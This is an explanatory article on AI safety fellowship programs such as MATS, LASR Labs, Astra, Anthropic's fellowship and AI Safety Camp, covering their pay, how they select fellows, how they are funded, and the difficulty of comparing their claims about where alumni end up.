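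The terms have improved quickly. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and LASR Labs paid £11,000. MATS has since raised its stipend by 28% and LASR Labs by 36%, and MATS has quadrupled the maximum a technical fellow can spend on computing. Competition for applicants may be one reason, although neither program cites it.

The choice of project may matter more than the money. Most MATS fellows define their own project with their mentor in the early weeks. Constellation first pairs Astra's empirical fellows with mentors, and the host organizations then pitch projects to them. Most fellows in the other stream work on their mentor's priorities, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. A few do independent research, for which Constellation sets a high bar.

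LASR Labs says it suits people who want to write an academic-style paper, like working in a team that holds them accountable, and are open to learning about many kinds of projects. It argues that three or four people working full time can be more rigorous than one. Half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort were accepted at NeurIPS, which supports its claim to be a good place to publish a paper. The disadvantage is that participants have to agree on a project and share the credit. MATS suits people who can direct their own work, and it advises those who mainly want structured coursework or a credential to reconsider.

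Few people will have offers from Astra, MATS and LASR Labs at once. Applications for Astra's current cohort closed on May 3, 2026, long before the winter rounds of the other two. MATS and LASR Labs both planned to send their winter offers in November, so some applicants probably had to choose between them.

### Anthropic's fellowship

Anthropic runs a fellowship that competes for many of the same people and pays much more. The stipend is $3,850 a week, or a little more than $65,000 over four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic also provides a shared workspace in Berkeley or London and about $15,000 a month for computing. A MATS fellow would need nine months, the main program plus a six-month extension, to receive the same amount as the Anthropic stipend.

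The entry requirements are similar too. Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program need strong Python but no doctorate, machine-learning experience or publications, according to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the careers office of USC's Viterbi engineering school. The next cohort should start in January 2027, the same month as MATS and LASR Labs.

Besides safety, Anthropic's fellowship has separate tracks for AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Fellows in any of these tracks work under Anthropic's staff on Anthropic's priorities, whereas MATS applicants can also choose mentors from government, nonprofits or other companies. Over 80% of earlier Anthropic fellows produced papers.

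Anthropic competes with the other programs but also works with them, since its researchers mentor at both MATS and Constellation. An applicant who turns down MATS for Anthropic's program still gets trained.

### New tracks, and the criticism about researchers

The programs increasingly cover the same subjects. SPAR and MATS have both added biosecurity. MATS now has a track for founders and field-builders, and Constellation has an incubator. AI Safety Camp has long described itself as "part incubator and part talent funnel", and Ellen wants it to incubate more projects, particularly ones that aim to slow AI development.

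MATS has also created a Residency for experienced people. Each resident works with MATS on an individual plan that includes a research schedule, and some have a partner who holds them to it. The next intake is in early 2027. The Residency seems closest to Constellation's Visiting Fellowship, so the two organizations now compete for established researchers as well as newcomers.

The founders' track partly addresses a criticism that became prominent in 2025, that the talent pipeline focuses too much on researchers. Critics counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who did not want to do research. They argued that AI safety needed managers, policy experts and communicators more than it needed researchers. Many people in those jobs had got into the field by being exceptionally good at research, which may not be what they do best. Someone who narrowly misses a place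 in a research fellowship could be far better at advocacy than the people who get in.

The critics also thought this affected hiring. An employer may trust a candidate who has done MATS to care about AI safety, but doubt an experienced manager from a technology company who has just discovered the field. Some people who hire for technical organizations disagreed. They said they could teach a researcher to manage people, but could not teach a manager enough mathematics and machine learning to set good priorities.

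That reply is persuasive for the head of a research team, but less so for a press officer or someone who lobbies legislators. MATS's new track doesn't help them much either, since it is for people who want to start something. Astra's strategy stream welcomes experience in policy and grantmaking, but its fellows mostly do research. SPAR and AI Safety Camp have more room for non-research projects. Two of the nine fellowships in Clay's dataset, Talos and Tarbell, prioritize finding jobs for their fellows.

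### What MATS selects for

People also disagree about which researchers MATS chooses. In an online discussion in 2025, Ryan Kidd said that MATS's selection had kept improving. One critic replied that the typical participant had become worse with each recent cohort, and that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. The critic accepted that recent participants might be better at machine learning, but thought they would contribute less to the field than earlier ones had.

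Kidd pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. The lower acceptance rate does little to answer the critic, who was worried about applicants who want the career and have learned what to put on the form. MATS attracts more of these applicants as it becomes more prestigious.

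The ratings are better evidence, but the critic suspected they had risen because more mentors wanted only skill in machine learning. Kidd said this was basically right and that he considered it a strength. Most mentors want people who can run experiments, and many of them think fellows can learn strategy on the job. He rejected the claim about half the participants as contrary to his own experience. He said MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people took part.

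The two mostly agreed about what MATS selects for but disagreed about whether those were the right criteria. The scoring formula for the Empirical track in summer 2026 fits their description. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, the formula gave research skills a weight of 50%, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. It gave no separate weight to understanding of AI risk, although applicants answered questions about that at an earlier stage.

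Another participant in the discussion, who has mentored at MATS, thought that most projects at a recent poster session were shallow. Three months is short for deep work, and fellows' careers benefit most from results that others can easily judge. The extension probably adds to the pressure to produce such results, since fellows need something to show the reviewers. This mentor had started choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking.

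Kidd expected mentors to put more weight on strategy again as AI takes over running experiments. LASR Labs, which now teaches its participants to automate their research, still lists machine-learning engineering first among the skills it wants.

### Competition for money

MATS, ARENA and LASR Labs all depend on Coefficient Giving, which made most of the grants below under its old name, Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research*, it recommended $3.4 million in June 2024 for two MATS cohorts, and another $2.3 million for the research expenses of the winter 2024–25 cohort. ARENA's January 2025 grant was for about $1 million, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*.

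Open Philanthropy also recommended about $289,000 for LASR Labs. Its parent organization, Arcadia Impact, got a further $1.6 million in October 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Arcadia Impact*, which reproduces the text of the grant. That money also paid for an office and for student and community groups in London, so it is unclear how much went to LASR Labs. Open Philanthropy gave $1.6 million in 2025 to LISA, where both ARENA and LASR Labs are based.

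MATS receives the largest sums. Its *Financial Transparency* page lists more than $20 million in cash donations for 2025. At least $8.2 million of this came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient Giving's money. MATS is expensive to run because it houses, feeds and pays its fellows. Stipends alone for 120 fellows at the new rate would cost about $2.3 million per cohort.

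Coefficient Giving may fund every program it thinks is good enough, so these grants don't prove that the programs take money from each other. But if one funder supports most of the programs, its opinion of each one matters a great deal, and a program it doesn't support has few other places to get money.

AI Safety Camp has struggled to raise money. Its organizers ran the ninth edition, for about 150 people, without pay. The camp estimated that a normal tenth edition would cost $313,000: $185,000 for participants' stipends, $126,000 for three organizers over six months, and $2,000 for software. It raised only enough for what it called a budget version.

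For the eleventh edition, Ellen asked for $300,000 and raised $45,115 on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The full amount would have covered stipends of $1,500 for each project lead and $1,000 for each team member who said the money would help. The camp ran 27 projects, about as many as $40,000 was expected to fund.

AI Safety Camp's appeal for its twelfth edition lists a basic cost of $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Raising $180,000 would let the organizers plan further ahead and look for another colleague. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also gives to MATS, offered to match donations until the end of March 2026. The amount still available for matching fell from $90,000 in one version of the appeal to $50,000 in the other, so donors had probably given about $40,000 in between.

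The basic budget for an edition of the camp is less than the stipends of seven MATS fellows. This makes the camp cheap per participant, but most participants work part time and get much less support than MATS fellows. The camp argues that it should be funded because it starts unusual projects that other programs neglect, such as legal work and campaigns to slow down AI. It thinks this should appeal to funders who doubt that researchers can make advanced AI safe in time.

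Small programs also have one fewer place to apply for funding. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants for AI safety, have decided to close it, although its parent organization has started another fund.

### Claimed results

Funders would find it easier to choose if they could compare results. One grantmaker told Clay that fellowships were puzzling to evaluate. The programs do publish figures that look comparable:

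| Program | Claim |
|---|---|
| MATS, earlier figure | 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 now work on AI safety |
| MATS, latest figure | 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | Over 80% of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety |
| Nine fellowships (Clay) | About 80% of alumni still work in AI safety |

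LASR Labs counts people who have "gone on to work" in the field, which could include some who have since left. MATS counts people who work in it now, and Constellation counts full-time jobs. These definitions would give different results for the same group of people, so the programs' figures don't show that LASR Labs does better than MATS.

In an older MATS alumni survey, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, 49% of respondents worked or interned on AI alignment or control and another 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78% in alignment work. Some independent researchers have good funding and produce important work, while others are looking for a job. A program that left out independent researchers would report 49% instead of 78%.

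Clay's figure is the roughest. When a reader asked how *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* defined work in AI safety, Clay replied that there was no formal definition and that the estimate came from "eyeballing it a bit". The estimate also relied partly on data extracted with AI tools. Clay estimated that another 4.5% or so of the fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the explicit safety teams. People disagree about whether to count these fellows as successes, since they may be helping to build the systems that others in the field worry about.

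Response rates matter as well. Suppose a program has 100 alumni, 60 answer its survey, and 54 of those work in the field. The program can report 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. MATS's survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, about a quarter of its alumni at the time. According to the unsigned analysis, the respondents were disproportionately people who had stayed involved or done well.

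The analysis reports respondents' answers inconsistently. Its table shows 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort at AI safety organizations, but its summary gives a range of 50% to more than 80%. Most cohorts had fewer than 16 respondents, so one or two people could change a cohort's percentage considerably.

Finally, the programs select different kinds of people. LASR Labs looks for applicants who want to join a technical safety team within a year, and many of them might have done so without the program. PIBBSS recruits academics, some of whom will return to their own disciplines. Even if both programs defined placement the same way and all their alumni responded to surveys, a lower placement rate for PIBBSS would not show that its fellowship was worse.

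### Who gets the credit

People who attend several programs can also be counted more than once. If a software engineer does a project at SPAR, attends ARENA, becomes a MATS fellow and then gets a job at Apollo Research, all three programs can truthfully report that one of their alumni works in AI safety. A funder who added up their figures would count the same hire three times.

Dividing the credit equally wouldn't solve this. If the engineer would have got into MATS without SPAR, then SPAR made no difference to the outcome. If Apollo would have hired the engineer six months later without MATS, then MATS only brought the job forward by six months. But if the engineer would not have got the job without all three programs, then each program gets credit for the whole career, and their counterfactual impacts add up to three careers instead of one.

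In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. That count probably leaves out many who did a junior program first.

Alumni can estimate what would have happened without a program. Ariel Gil started what became the AI Standards Lab at AI Safety Camp, and guessed that without the camp he would have entered the field full time at least a year later. In the older MATS survey, 78% of respondents thought that, had they not attended, they might not or probably would not have produced their publication. Such answers are more useful than a list of employers, but they are guesses, and alumni who are grateful to a program may overstate its effect.

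Respondents to the 2025 survey also described what MATS had done for them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The field gains when a fellow becomes a better researcher, but it may not gain when a stronger resume gets the fellow a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken.

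Kidd has said he would bet that SPAR participants have significantly less research impact, on average, than MATS fellows. He is probably right, since SPAR accepts less experienced people, pays no stipends and lets them work part time. He acknowledged that there could be plenty of confounders. For example, MATS fellows might do better because they were better researchers when they arrived. Even if he is right, a cheap program with a lower average impact could still achieve more per dollar.

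Kidd suggested a study that would follow the alumni of several programs, including PIBBSS and ERA. Clay is looking for collaborators to study counterfactual impact, and several fellowship leaders have told Clay that they want a measure of it. Following alumni would fix the inconsistent definitions, but to account for differences in who gets in, a study would also need to follow rejected applicants. MATS could start with the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list and compare those who never got a place with the fellows whom mentors had ranked just above them.
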